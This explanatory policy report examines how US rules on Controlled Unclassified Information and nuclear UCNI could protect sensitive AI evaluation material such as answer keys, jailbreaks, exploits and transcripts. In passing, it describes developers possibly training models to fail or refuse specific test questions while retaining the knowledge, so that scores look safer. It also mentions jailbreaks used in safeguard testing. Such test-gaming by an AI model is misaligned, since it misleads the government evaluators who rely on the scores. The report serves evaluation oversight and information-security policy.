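# Controlled Unclassified Information as a Middle Tier for Sensitive AI Test Material

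## Why some AI test material is too sensitive to publish but not classified

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon or break into a computer system. AI companies run these evaluations on new models, and so do government institutes and independent research groups. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting the evaluations (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), describes them as a key component of the companies' safety policies, of voluntary commitments to the White House and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

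To test whether an AI model can explain a dangerous procedure, evaluators have to write down what a correct explanation contains. The resulting files may be too hazardous to publish online, and publishing them would also spoil the test. But most of them probably don't meet the standard for classification, the system that protects government secrets. The United States already has rules for sensitive information that isn't classified, chiefly those on Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), and AI test material is a new candidate for them.

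### What an evaluation uses and produces

"Test material" here means everything an evaluation uses or produces. The simplest evaluation is an exam in which experts write questions and an answer key, and a person or program marks the model's replies. The key is a list of letters for multiple-choice questions and a set of grading rules for open-ended ones. These rules state what a good answer must contain and often which mistakes lose marks.

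Cyber evaluations instead test models on software. *CyberDualEval* (2026) contains 430 tasks built from vulnerabilities. Each task has three phases (analyzing the flaw, demonstrating that it is real, and writing an exploit for it), for a total of 1,290 items. A subset also includes environments for running the model's code and checks for whether it worked. Such test material therefore includes working software and sometimes working attacks.

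Other evaluations, called human uplift studies, measure how much better people perform with an AI model than without one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the internet. The method is still unsettled, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, is taking comments until February 22 on a draft guide, announced in its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is the current administration's term for AI.) In these studies, the test material also includes the participants' written work.

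Testers also write prompts, the instructions that surround a question, and look for ways to bring out a model's full abilities. When testing a model's safeguards, they include jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. The test produces results and transcripts of everything the model wrote. The results can range from one percentage per model to a record of every question each model got right.

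Outsiders need some of this material to judge a company's safety claims. McCaslin and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts, ask developers to report the number and type of questions, how the graders worked, which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active and how humans did on the same test. They also ask for one example question with a response, but not the whole question set. Where even these details are hazardous, they advise the developer to leave them out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that third party. The advice is sensible, but it depends on the third party having somewhere safe to keep the details and some rule about who else may see them.

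### Two reasons for withholding

Some test material would help an attacker. An answer key on laboratory troubleshooting collects verified advice that otherwise exists in the memories of people who have done the work. Even a question without its answer can be informative, since it shows which steps tend to go wrong. McCaslin and colleagues use the term "information/attention hazards" for details that may be useful in themselves or may just draw a malicious reader's notice to a promising route.

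The other reason to withhold test material is that publishing it can make scores less meaningful. Developers train language models on large amounts of text, much of it from the web. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, a model may later reproduce them, and its score then reflects memory more than ability. Researchers call this contamination, and it can be deliberate. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that more than 100 conference participants helped to shape, recommends keeping evaluation resources secure so that developers have less chance to game them.

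Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but a high score on a test of weapons knowledge is bad news. A developer may therefore be tempted to train the model to refuse or fail the particular questions on the test while leaving the underlying knowledge in place. Accidental contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is, while deliberate training against the test makes it look safer, which is the more worrying error for a government that relies on the score.

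The two reasons cover different material, roughly as follows.

| Material | Could it help an attacker? | Would publication spoil the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and tasks | Sometimes: a question can reveal which step is the obstacle | Yes |
| Answer key | Often, if the questions are open-ended and the key holds an expert's solution | Yes |
| Grading rules | Often: they list what a working answer contains | Yes |
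| Prompts and jailbreaks | Yes, against any model on which they still work | Partly: developers can train against the exact wording |
| Cyber environments and exploits | Yes, until someone fixes the flaw | Yes |
| Transcripts | Yes, where the model answered well | Yes: they usually repeat the questions |
| Question-by-question results | A little: they show which model is good at which step | A little |
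| Overall scores | Hardly | No |

Most of this material is sensitive both because it could help attackers and because models could be trained on it, which would contaminate the test. People tend to confuse these two reasons, but they call for different precautions. An AI company's safety staff can be trusted with an answer key that must be kept from attackers, and they may be the people who most need it. To prevent contamination, however, the company that trains the model is the first that should be denied access. Contamination stops mattering once the testers retire the test, while a hazardous answer key stays hazardous for as long as the procedure it describes works.

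*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many tasks in these benchmarks no longer give useful information about what new models can do. The tasks that still separate one model from another are difficult, and recent gains are concentrated in tasks that researchers think bear on real-world risk. If that continues, evaluators will have to write harder questions, closer to what an attacker would need to know, and the share of test material that is hazardous in itself will probably rise.

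### Public, controlled and classified

Information held by the US government is public, unclassified but controlled, or classified. Public information includes anything the government can release to anyone who asks. Agencies must protect controlled information even though it is not legally secret.

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the standard for classification. An official with the authority to classify must reasonably expect that unauthorized disclosure would damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The level depends on the expected harm, which is "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The information must also concern one of the subjects listed in the order, which include weapons of mass destruction and scientific or technological matters relating to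 national security. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. Under the order, officials must not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so.

Questions about laboratory work with viruses could well meet the subject condition, but the damage condition is harder to meet. Much of what such a test covers is in journals and graduate courses, or is common knowledge among people who work with viruses, and an official would struggle to name the harm that one more copy would do. However, the order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that the separate items do not and that meets the damage standard by itself. A long, expert-checked answer key might qualify on that ground. Most test material is therefore likely to be unclassified, though individual pieces could be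 classified.

Classification also has practical drawbacks. Every reader needs a security clearance and a need to know, and the files have to stay on approved systems. Many of the academic scientists who write the questions have no clearance, and neither do many of the people who build and test AI models.

Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) is unclassified information, held by or for the executive branch, that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) is an older and narrower category. It covers unclassified government information on nuclear facilities, materials and weapons whose dissemination is restricted under the Atomic Energy Act. By contrast, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records and requires the agency to release them unless one of nine exemptions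 applies.

### What evaluators publish and what they keep back

Evaluators have had to settle these questions for themselves, and two older tests illustrate the main options. In March 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They filtered out sensitive material and published the rest. The remaining questions test knowledge close to the dangerous kind, on the theory that a model that does well on them will also do well on the dangerous material. Filtering keeps sensitive material from attackers but doesn't prevent contamination, because the questions and answers have been open to every developer since release. It also makes the test somewhat less realistic. *SciHazard* (2026), a later benchmark of scientific risks, groups WMDP with tests of "factual recall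 rather than actionable scenarios".

In April 2025, Jasper Götting and colleagues published the method and scores for the Virology Capabilities Test but did not release the full question set. The test has 322 questions with images about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3, then a leading model, scored 43.8%. Readers could therefore learn that a model had outscored experts without seeing the questions.

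Newer tests mostly follow this second pattern. DualChem, which the data company Scale AI published on October 28, 2026, consists of 600 laboratory chemistry questions written so that either a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm could ask them. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that the more than 30 models Scale tested averaged about 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%. In a companion experiment, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks alone and about 48% with a model's help. The models often recognized that a question was potentially dual-use but usually gave a substantive answer anyway.

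Scale published these figures and a research paper but withheld the data. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, cited contamination as the reason in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), saying that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so a trustworthy test must be new to them. He did not mention attackers in that explanation, although the questions concern chemistry that could do harm. Gray Swan, a private firm that tests models, gives the same reason in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from 17 benchmarks, including how well models' safeguards hold against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. The company keeps the items private "so they stay out of training data".

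Laws usually restrict information because disclosing it would cause some harm, and an evaluator who cites only contamination has not shown such harm. Scale and Gray Swan may well be concerned about both contamination and harm. But to justify controlling DualChem's answer key, an official would need to explain why the chemistry is dangerous, for each question or at least each topic, and the published explanation would be of little help.

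NIST has gone furthest in applying the existing rules to unreleased test data. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that the agency announced its AI Technology Evaluation program (AITE) on July 27, 2026. The program tests models on data that their developers never see. Some outside organizations supply the datasets, others supply the models, and NIST runs the tests and posts the scores. In the program's road map, NIST (2026) explains that using unreleased data removes the potential for contamination and allows tests on data "where public distribution is undesired". In its *FAQs* for participants, NIST promises that submitted data and models "will be treated and protected as controlled unclassified information".

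That is a direct but modest precedent for handling AI test material as CUI. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tests, which cover tuning quantum devices (641 trials), checking variants in the human genome (10,000) and recognizing emergencies in public-safety images (3,000). None measures a dangerous capability. The promise is also in some tension with the road map, which lists sufficient security for CUI data among the features of the program "in its full realization", after several phases of growth. Treating a file as CUI may differ from having a system built to hold other agencies' CUI, but a supplier of hazardous data would want to know which one the program offers.

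### The government's own testing center

A different part of NIST tests AI for national security risks. It began as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. NIST's notice of November 24, 2026 uses a newer abbreviation, CAISSI, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) gives the full name, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The likely reason for the change is an executive order to rename AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects on another agency. CAISSI is the current name, but CAISI appears on the testing agreements and in most of the center's record, and is still easier to trace.

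NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 5, 2026) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, under which CAISI tests models before their public release and continues to study them afterwards. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 such evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The agreements are voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalized a framework in August for testing models' hacking abilities, which is also voluntary.

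According to the May release, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can see what the models know even when the safeguards would hide it. A transcript from such a model may contain a full answer where the public version would have refused, which makes it some of the most hazardous material an evaluation can produce. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, provides for a classified cyber benchmark, so the government has a place for material it judges to be secret. Experts from several agencies also take part in evaluations and give feedback, but the release describes no rules for what they may read, keep or pass on when the material is not secret.

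### An invented example

Suppose a group of virologists writes 300 troubleshooting questions. Each describes a failed laboratory procedure and asks what the scientist should change. They also write an answer key with a short explanation for every question. They then run the test on several AI models, save the transcripts and calculate the scores.

By the reasoning above, the overall scores are safe to publish, and the public has a good claim to them. The questions vary in how much they reveal, and some reveal no more than a textbook exercise. A would-be attacker would most want the answer key and the transcripts of correct answers. If the questions appeared online, all 300 would be useless as a test within a training cycle or so.

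Two identical versions of this test set could have different origins. In version A, the virologists write it under a contract with a federal agency, which pays for the work and receives the files. In version B, a private nonprofit writes it with its own money and no government involvement. Both versions carry the same danger and the same risk of contamination, but the law already treats them differently when it comes to classification. An official could classify version A on finding that its release would damage national security, but could not ordinarily classify version B, because the government did not commission it and does not own or control it. Real cases can fall between the two. DualChem's questions came from a private company, but the government chose chemistry as the subject, and government experts helped set the scope under a joint research agreement.

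## What information can be controlled, and who decides

The CUI rules, like the classification order, treat the two versions of the virologists' test differently. They can apply to version A, which the virologists wrote for a federal agency, but not to version B while it stays on the nonprofit's own computers. However dangerous version A is, it can be CUI only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy already allows agencies to control that kind of information. For much of a virology test, it is hard to find one.

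### What counts as CUI

President Obama created the CUI program by executive order in November 2010, and the National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016) set out the detailed rule. Until then, agencies used their own labels and procedures for sensitive files. According to the rule's opening section in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), this patchwork led agencies to mark information inconsistently, restrict it more than necessary and create obstacles to sharing it. The program's designers therefore wanted to limit agencies' secrecy as well as protect information, which explains several features that look odd from the standpoint of AI safety.

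Section 2002.4(h) of the rule defines CUI by its origin and by the legal authority for controlling it. The executive branch must create or possess the information, or someone else must create or possess it on the government's behalf. A contractor's files can therefore be CUI before any agency receives a copy. Arizona State University's guidance for its researchers lists three ways CUI enters a federally sponsored project: the agency supplies it for the proposal, the agency supplies it during the work, or the university generates it, "as determined by the government". An answer key that virologists write under a federal contract is contractor-generated information.

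The definition leaves out classified information. It also leaves out information that a private organization keeps in its own systems, unless the information came from an agency or the organization created or holds it for one. Ownership matters less than who holds the copy and for whom. A company's trade secrets, for which the government has a category, can become CUI once an agency has a copy. Mississippi State University's *What is Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)?* therefore simplifies slightly when it tells researchers that CUI does not include "proprietary information owned by or created for a private sector entity".

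For information to qualify as Controlled Unclassified Information, a law, regulation or government-wide policy must require or specifically permit agencies to use safeguarding controls, which govern how people store and protect the information, or dissemination controls, which limit who may receive it. A statute qualifies, for instance, if it exempts the information from a disclosure requirement or makes an agency responsible for protecting it. An agency head's general power to make decisions and risk assessments does not qualify, whatever its source.

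If a scientist at CAISI read version A's answer key and correctly concluded that a dozen of the answers would help someone grow a dangerous virus, that risk assessment would not make the answers CUI. The agency also could not invent its own label, because the rule forbids any controls on unclassified information outside the CUI program. Under the rule, marking information that doesn't qualify is "misuse of CUI," as is careless disclosure. CAISI would not have to post the key online, and it would still have to handle the key under the general federal law on information security, which covers government information that is neither classified nor controlled. But it could not attach the CUI handling rules to the key when passing it to another agency or a contractor.

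Under the Controlled Unclassified Information rules, agencies can't respond to a new hazard until Congress, a regulator or the White House has acted. This is strange for a system that exists to protect sensitive information. The argument for the limit is that officials who can withhold whatever they judge sensitive will withhold too much, and that outsiders can rarely check their judgment.

### Basic and Specified CUI, and the Registry

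Some authorities require agencies to protect information but don't specify how. Information under these is CUI Basic, and a single set of handling rules applies to it. Other authorities set their own handling rules, and information under those is CUI Specified. Where such an authority covers only some aspects of handling, the Basic rules apply to the rest.

The Department of Commerce's *Basic CUI User Awareness Training* (2026) describes Specified as "simply different" from Basic and warns staff not to mistake it for a higher grade of secrecy. A Specified authority may set stricter rules than Basic, or just different ones. Commerce is the parent department of NIST and CAISI, so CAISI staff who handled a controlled test set would work under its policy. The *DOC CUI Policy* (2019) also covers outsiders who handle the department's CUI under contracts, grants, information-sharing agreements and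 similar arrangements. The federal rule applies to private organizations through such agreements rather than directly.

Agencies may use only the categories in the CUI Registry, a public list that gives the legal authority for each. The National Archives currently lists 126, including ammonium nitrate, juvenile records and the service contracts of ocean carriers. No category's name refers to AI, model testing or pathogens, but the names are an unreliable guide to what the categories cover. Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information seems to fit a chemistry test, but it comes from a program for securing chemical plants. A category whose name seems irrelevant may rest on a broad statute.

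To add a category, an agency needs a law, regulation or government-wide policy to base it on. The agency's senior official for CUI submits any such authority that the agency wants to use and the Registry does not yet include. The official also coordinates with the National Archives on proposed laws and rules that would create or change a category. The Archives' Information Security Oversight Office, which runs the program, then approves and publishes the category, but the procedure does not let the office supply an authority if the agency has none.

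The authority need not be an act of Congress. The change log in the National Archives' *CUI Registry* shows that the physical security category draws on an order of the General Services Administration, the government's property manager, and that the privacy category has drawn on memoranda from the White House budget office. An agency with the power to regulate a subject could therefore write a regulation and submit it without a new statute, though this takes far longer than stamping a file.

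The Archives has added few categories lately. It created nine provisional ones in September 2018 and five ordinary ones that October. The last new category in the log, Operations Security, dates from April 2020, and the last change of any kind from September 2022. Approval may be difficult to get, or agencies may have finished listing the laws they already had. All nine provisional categories are still provisional, which suggests that status can last a long time.

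### The stricter test for nuclear information

UCNI is now one of the Registry's categories, under the name "Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information - Energy", but the rule behind it demands more of the officials who use it. Under the Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2008), information must meet five conditions:

- It is government information, meaning any fact or concept that the executive branch owns or controls, or that someone produced by or for it.
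- It concerns atomic energy defense programs, which make, maintain or use nuclear weapons or handle material fit for them.
- It falls in one of three subject areas: the design of facilities that produce or use nuclear material; security measures for those facilities or for nuclear material in them or in transit; and the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons or components that the government once classified as Restricted Data, the Atomic Energy Act's own class of secrets.
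- It meets the adverse effect test.
- No exemption covers it.

Under the adverse effect test, an official must determine that unauthorized dissemination "could reasonably be expected to result in a significant adverse effect" on public health and safety or on the common defense and security. The official must also trace that effect to a significantly greater likelihood of either the illegal production of a nuclear weapon or the theft, diversion or sabotage of nuclear material, equipment or facilities. Calling a document sensitive, or showing that a criminal would find it interesting, isn't enough. When a commenter on the 2008 revision proposed removing the first "significant", the Department of Energy refused because Congress had put the word in the statute.

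The Department of Energy's 1985 version of the rule helped officials apply the test by listing ways in which information might assist a criminal: in choosing a target, planning and committing the act, measuring its success, making or detonating a device, or dispersing hazardous material. The department later dropped the list, but a similar one would suit AI test material. Evaluators who write questions about making a weapon usually know which step each question concerns. An official could use that knowledge to explain how a particular answer would raise the likelihood of an attack, instead of treating the whole file as dangerous.

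The exemptions cover basic scientific information, the results of research aimed at fundamental understanding instead of practical use. They also cover radiation exposure data and other personal health information, information on transporting low-level radioactive waste, and the security information that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls separately for the facilities it licenses. Officials may not use UCNI to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and they must apply only the minimum restrictions needed for safety and security. The rule requires the department's Office of Classification to report each quarter on any information it has newly identified as UCNI. The report must explain how the information meets the conditions and why the restrictions are the minimum needed.

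### Who makes the decision

The Secretary of Energy or a designee decides in general terms what information qualifies as UCNI. In practice, the director of the Office of Classification makes these decisions, according to a Department of Energy web page online in 2017. If the information belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, the director coordinates with that agency's head of security. The office writes the decisions into detailed guidance.

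Employees called Reviewing Officials then apply the guidance to particular documents. Each must complete a course and pass a test on using the guidance. Officials may not delegate their authority. An appointment lasts at most three years and ends sooner if the official changes jobs. Officials who still need the authority at the end of the term must retake the test.

Anyone who writes or holds a document that might contain UCNI must send it to a Reviewing Official before finalizing it, filing it or sending it outside the organization. Under the Department of Energy's current procedure, the official first checks whether the document is already widely available, for example in a public library or through an ordinary internet search. If it is, the official can't control it. Otherwise, the official compares its contents with the guidance. An official who finds no guidance on the subject but thinks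 the information should be UCNI must send the document to a more senior official, ideally with a written recommendation.

The check for public availability applies to documents rather than facts, so officials may control information in a document that is not widely available even if the same information has been published elsewhere. A similar rule for AI tests would leave journals uncontrolled but let officials control an answer key that an expert compiled from them. That seems right for test material, since much of an answer key's value to an attacker comes from the expert's selection and checking.

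Under the CUI rule, an "authorized holder" decides whether a particular document is CUI. This is a person or organization that the rule permits to designate or handle CUI. The holder determines that the information falls in a Registry category and tells recipients its status. Agencies have to run training programs, but the rule has no equivalent of the Reviewing Official's test and three-year term. A contractor can't make the decision alone because, as Arizona State University tells its staff, only the federal sponsor or agency can officially designate information as CUI. For version A, the decision falls to someone at the agency that commissioned the test, who may know much more about AI than about information law.

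### How critics narrowed the nuclear rule

The precedent for UCNI was section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1980 to have the Nuclear Regulatory Commission protect unclassified security details about the facilities it licenses. The Department of Energy wanted a similar power over its own defense programs. In its history of the law, the department said that terrorist violence was becoming more frequent and sophisticated, and that some sensitive information could not be classified for operational or legal reasons. Congress responded with section 148, which Physics Today's *DOE proposal to restrict nuclear information strongly opposed* dates to December 1981.

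The department's first draft rule, published on April 1, 1983, defined nuclear material as any material the Secretary determined to be nuclear material. It also let the Secretary designate information that the rule did not describe. Eighteen Democratic members of Congress wrote that they had intended only "minimum restrictions". The National Archives, which now runs the CUI program, told the department that it was "bad policy" to protect a category of information nobody had yet defined.

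Universities worried about their teaching and their libraries. Gerald Lieberman, a vice provost at Stanford, wrote that the definition seemed to cover much of the university's coursework in physics, electrical engineering and materials science, and perhaps political science courses on arms control. He feared that it also covered an "unknowable subset" of the five million volumes in Stanford's research libraries. Harvard objected that even a narrow reading would chill academic discussion. Sheldon Steinbach of the American Council on Education complained that the department wouldn't review or mark documents it had already released, so universities would have to find the restricted ones themselves and face penalties if they missed any.

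Sandra Peterson testified for the American Library Association that 36 academic research libraries held more than 300,000 microfiche of reports from the department and its predecessors. Many had been on open shelves for years.

Thomas Davies, a retired rear admiral and former arms control official, argued that secrecy could make nuclear material less safe. After *The New York Times* used FOIA to learn how much nuclear material commercial plants could not account for, the plants improved their accounting. Davies accepted that some information needed protection but thought agencies often withheld information because it was easier than applying rigorous standards. His example supports publishing AI test scores even when the questions are secret, since bad results put pressure on developers to fix the problem.

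F. Charles Gilbert, a deputy assistant secretary at the department, defended the draft at the hearings. He said that terrorists were growing more capable and that the rule would cover only information the government had generated. He also promised that the department would not restrict material that had already circulated widely. A revised draft followed in August 1984. The Association of College & Research Libraries' *Washington Hotline* reported that Peterson still questioned the idea of restricting unclassified information but praised the department for a "realistic approach". By then, the department had agreed not to retrieve documents from libraries or make private individuals review unmarked ones.

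The final rule of April 1985 answered most of the complaints, though not all of them completely.

| Complaint about the 1983 draft | What the 1985 rule did |
|---|---|
| The Secretary could restrict information that the rule did not describe | Required all UCNI to fall in one of three categories and meet the adverse effect test |
| "Nuclear material" could mean anything | Let the Secretary add materials only if they had a use in nuclear weapons and could do serious harm in the wrong hands |
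| The rule reached university research | Exempted basic science, and applied science except on facility design, security and formerly classified weapon design |
| Libraries would have to search and lock up their collections | Exempted widely disseminated documents, and defined unauthorized dissemination so that it covered only marked ones |
| The public would lose safety and environmental data | Exempted radiation exposure data, and most other safety and environmental information unless it revealed a weakness or design element that was itself UCNI |

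The 2008 revision simplified the process and shortened the list of exemptions. It no longer exempts applied science, for example. But the department also narrowed its definitions of the facilities the rule covers. When one commenter pointed out that a determined criminal could ask a librarian to find an obscure report, the department replied that any report that can be found in a library, with or without help, is in the public domain and cannot be UCNI.

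These disputes matter for AI because universities write many of the questions in tests of dangerous knowledge, and they would object to a vague rule today for much the same reasons. Most of the changes they won in the 1980s clarified what the rule covered. The department kept its power over the information that had worried Congress, and the exemptions helped everyone else see that the rule did not apply to them.

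### Harm or authority

A Reviewing Official can mark a document as UCNI only because the department has found that releasing that kind of information would make a particular harm more likely. An official designating CUI has to find an authority in the Registry, but the CUI rule does not add a harm test. A CUI category can still include one if the underlying law does, as with the UCNI rule, which is an authority in the Registry. In other cases Congress considered the harm when it passed the law, and officials don't have to consider it again.

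Under a harm test like UCNI's, an official could control an AI test set's answer key and release the overall scores, because only the key would help an attacker. Under an authority test, the result depends on the wording of a statute that probably had nothing to do with AI. The official may find no authority to control even the most dangerous answer, or may find authority broad enough to cover the scores too.

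A harm test is harder to apply, however, than checking whether the Registry lists an authority, which anyone can do. Virologists can disagree about whether an answer would help an attacker, and officials without a scientific background may control too much out of caution. Under UCNI, specialists decide in advance which kinds of information would be harmful and write guidance for everyone else. AI evaluators would need to do the same, and to update the guidance as models and published science change.

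### Which categories fit the virology test

Version A meets the origin requirement but still needs a category, and several are worth trying.

**Export-controlled information.** US law restricts the export of dual-use technology and of items that would help spread biological weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*. An official would have to review the 300 answers one by one, because an answer on producing a listed pathogen might count as controlled technology, while one on why a routine cell culture died probably would not. Published information is generally outside the export rules.

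The Registry also has a category for export-controlled research. The National Archives' *CUI Category* page for it cites one authority, a Commerce Department regulation on when researchers count as free to publish. Export rules generally exempt fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. But a contract for a secret test has to forbid publication, so the virologists probably couldn't claim that exemption. Losing it would remove one obstacle to controlling their harmful answers, but it would not make harmless answers controlled technology.

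**Information systems vulnerability information.** This category is the most promising one for a cyber evaluation, though it is no use for virology. The National Archives' *CUI Category* entry describes information that could harm information systems if left unprotected, which seems to cover any working exploit. Its two authorities are narrower, because both come from the law on federal agencies' own information security. One covers agencies' security programs, and the other covers evaluations of those programs. The category fits well for a cyber task built on an unfixed flaw in software that agencies use. It is harder to justify for a flaw in a program that no agency runs, or for a flaw that everybody patched years ago.

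According to the National Archives' *CUI Category* entry, a broader provisional category written for the Department of Homeland Security includes information on "developing or current technology" whose release could hinder the department's objectives. That wording could cover a good deal of AI test material, but it refers to Homeland Security's objectives, not NIST's.

An archived copy of the National Archives' *CUI Registry* describes **controlled technical information** as technical information with a military or space application. The Pentagon requires its contractors to protect it. If the Pentagon had commissioned version A to prepare for biological attacks, an official could reasonably argue that the answer key belongs in this category. That would be harder to argue if a civilian agency had paid for it. Cyber exploits have a more obvious military use than the answer key.

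**Proprietary business information.** The National Archives' *CUI Category* description covers trade secrets, product research and development, and information about a company's existing and future products. Transcripts from an unreleased model fit this category, especially if the company has removed the model's safeguards for the test. A record of which questions the model got right might also fit. The category is also the most likely basis for NIST's promise to protect the datasets that companies submit to its AI evaluation program. But it protects companies from their competitors. The virologists in version A may have no commercial secret, and a company that has one could generally agree to publish it, even if it is dangerous.

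**Information from joint research agreements.** A federal technology transfer law lets agencies protect results of cooperative research with companies for up to five years. The results must be ones that would count as confidential business information if the company had supplied them. The Registry has no category named for these agreements, so an official would have to find the law under another heading. Version A does not qualify because it came from an ordinary contract. DualChem, which Scale AI produced under a joint research agreement with the government, is a better candidate if its agreement falls under this law. The five-year limit is sensible for a commercial secret but too short for a method of making a toxic chemical.

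The answer would be simpler if the virologists were nuclear engineers writing for the Department of Energy. The department could treat questions about enrichment plant design or shipment security as UCNI if they met the adverse effect test, while the basic science exemption would exclude ordinary nuclear physics questions. The Registry has no similar category for biology. An agency could probably control some of version A's transcripts as proprietary information and a few of its answers under export law, but it would have no clear authority to control the rest of the answer key, which is the part that most needs protection.

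### Why version B is outside CUI

Because the nonprofit wrote version B for its own purposes, the files are not CUI as long as they stay in its own systems, even if every answer matches a Registry category. Writing "CUI" at the top of each page would have no legal effect. The nonprofit can protect the files with passwords and confidentiality agreements. Some of the laws behind the categories may still apply to it directly. Export controls, for instance, bind private organizations whether or not the government has seen their files.

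If the nonprofit sends CAISI a copy, the government possesses that copy, and CAISI can control it if a category fits. The nonprofit's original does not change status. When CAISI runs the questions on a model, the transcripts belong to the government and can also be CUI if a category fits. If CAISI then sends those transcripts to the nonprofit under an agreement with CUI terms, the nonprofit has to protect them according to federal rules, even though it could still keep its own, better answers in an ordinary shared folder.

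## How controlled information is marked, shared and released from control

Suppose the agency that commissioned version A is CAISI. An official there reviews the 300 answers and finds that twelve contain technology that US export law controls. Those twelve can be CUI because that law provides the required legal authority. The other 288 are ordinary government information, but they are in the same file. The official has to mark the file, decide who may have it and, if possible, set a date for the controls to end.

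### Marking the answer key

A banner goes at the top of each page that contains CUI. For this answer key it could read:

**CUI//EXPT//DL ONLY**

| Part of the banner | Meaning | When it must appear |
|---|---|---|
| CUI | The document contains controlled information | Always |
| EXPT | The category is Export Controlled | Always for CUI Specified; for CUI Basic, each agency sets its own policy |
| DL ONLY | Only people and organizations on an attached list may receive it | Only if the agency has chosen this limit |

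If the export authority were Specified, the code would be SP-EXPT. The National Archives' marking list gives both forms for this category, and the official has to check which authority applies to the twelve answers.

Agencies have different rules for this marking. The federal rule lets them write "CONTROLLED" instead of "CUI", but the Department of Commerce's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) Guidelines* (2019) do not. The guidelines require the category code only for CUI Specified, while the department's current training also requires it for CUI Basic. The training's policy is better for test material because a bare "CUI" would not show a recipient which law applied, and export law has different consequences from trade secret law.

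The first page must also identify the agency that designated the information, usually in a line beginning "Controlled by". DCSA, the Pentagon's security agency for contractors, prescribes four lines that give the responsible office, the category, any limit on distribution and a contact. Its guide allows contractors to create and mark CUI documents, so on a Pentagon contract the virologists could mark their documents themselves.

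With only twelve controlled answers out of 300, the official has good reason to use portion marks, which are short labels in front of each paragraph or item. The twelve would get "CUI" and the rest "U", for uncontrolled. The federal rule encourages portion marks but doesn't require them, and an official who marks one item has to mark them all. Without the marks, a reader can't tell which answers the export authority covers and will probably treat the whole key as controlled. But if the material is hazardous, the marks also show a thief which answers to read first. The official could avoid this by moving the twelve into a separate file.

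Transcripts are harder to mark because running the test once on ten models produces 3,000 answers. When marking each item is impractical, the rule allows another obvious warning, such as a notice that appears when someone opens the system or a statement in the user's access agreement. An agency's senior CUI official can also waive marking inside the agency if it is too burdensome, but staff must mark the files before sending them anywhere else.

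Under the Code of Federal Regulations, information that qualifies as CUI needs the same handling whether or not anyone has marked it. A tester who pastes one of the twelve answers into an unmarked email is still sending CUI. The rule also covers re-use, which includes paraphrasing controlled information in a new document. If a grading program quotes the answer key when it explains a score, its output needs the marking too. Old labels such as "For Official Use Only" are void, and a document that carries one may or may not contain CUI.

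UCNI markings contain more information about the decision to control a document than CUI markings do. The front of the document must show the Reviewing Official's name, the date, the guidance the official used, and a warning about civil and criminal penalties. Someone who doubts the decision therefore knows whom to ask and which text to check, whereas a CUI document need only identify an agency. The Department of Energy's rule also provides a label, "Protect as UCNI Pending Review", for documents that the holder sends outside the organization for review before any official has judged them. The CUI rule has no equivalent, though AI testers could use one every day, since nobody knows whether a model has written something dangerous until somebody reads the transcript.

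### Lawful government purpose

No one needs a security clearance to receive CUI. Agencies should share it when doing so furthers a lawful government purpose, complies with the law behind the category, breaks no other law and respects any approved limit on distribution. A lawful government purpose is any activity that the US government authorizes or recognizes as within its own legal authority or that of bodies outside the executive branch, such as local police. The sharing only has to further that activity, so the sender doesn't have to show that the recipient couldn't do the job without the document. The requirement sounds stricter when the Department of Commerce tells the public that CUI requires a lawful government purpose, "not just a need to know".

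Before sending CUI outside the executive branch, the sender must reasonably expect that the recipients are authorized to have it and know the basics of handling it. The agency should also sign an agreement with them whenever feasible. The agreement must require them to follow the CUI rules and report any failure to do so, and it must state that misuse can bring penalties under the relevant laws. If the agency cannot sign an agreement but its mission requires sharing, it must tell the recipient that the government "strongly encourages" protection. This encouragement is not binding, although the law behind the information's category may still bind the recipient.

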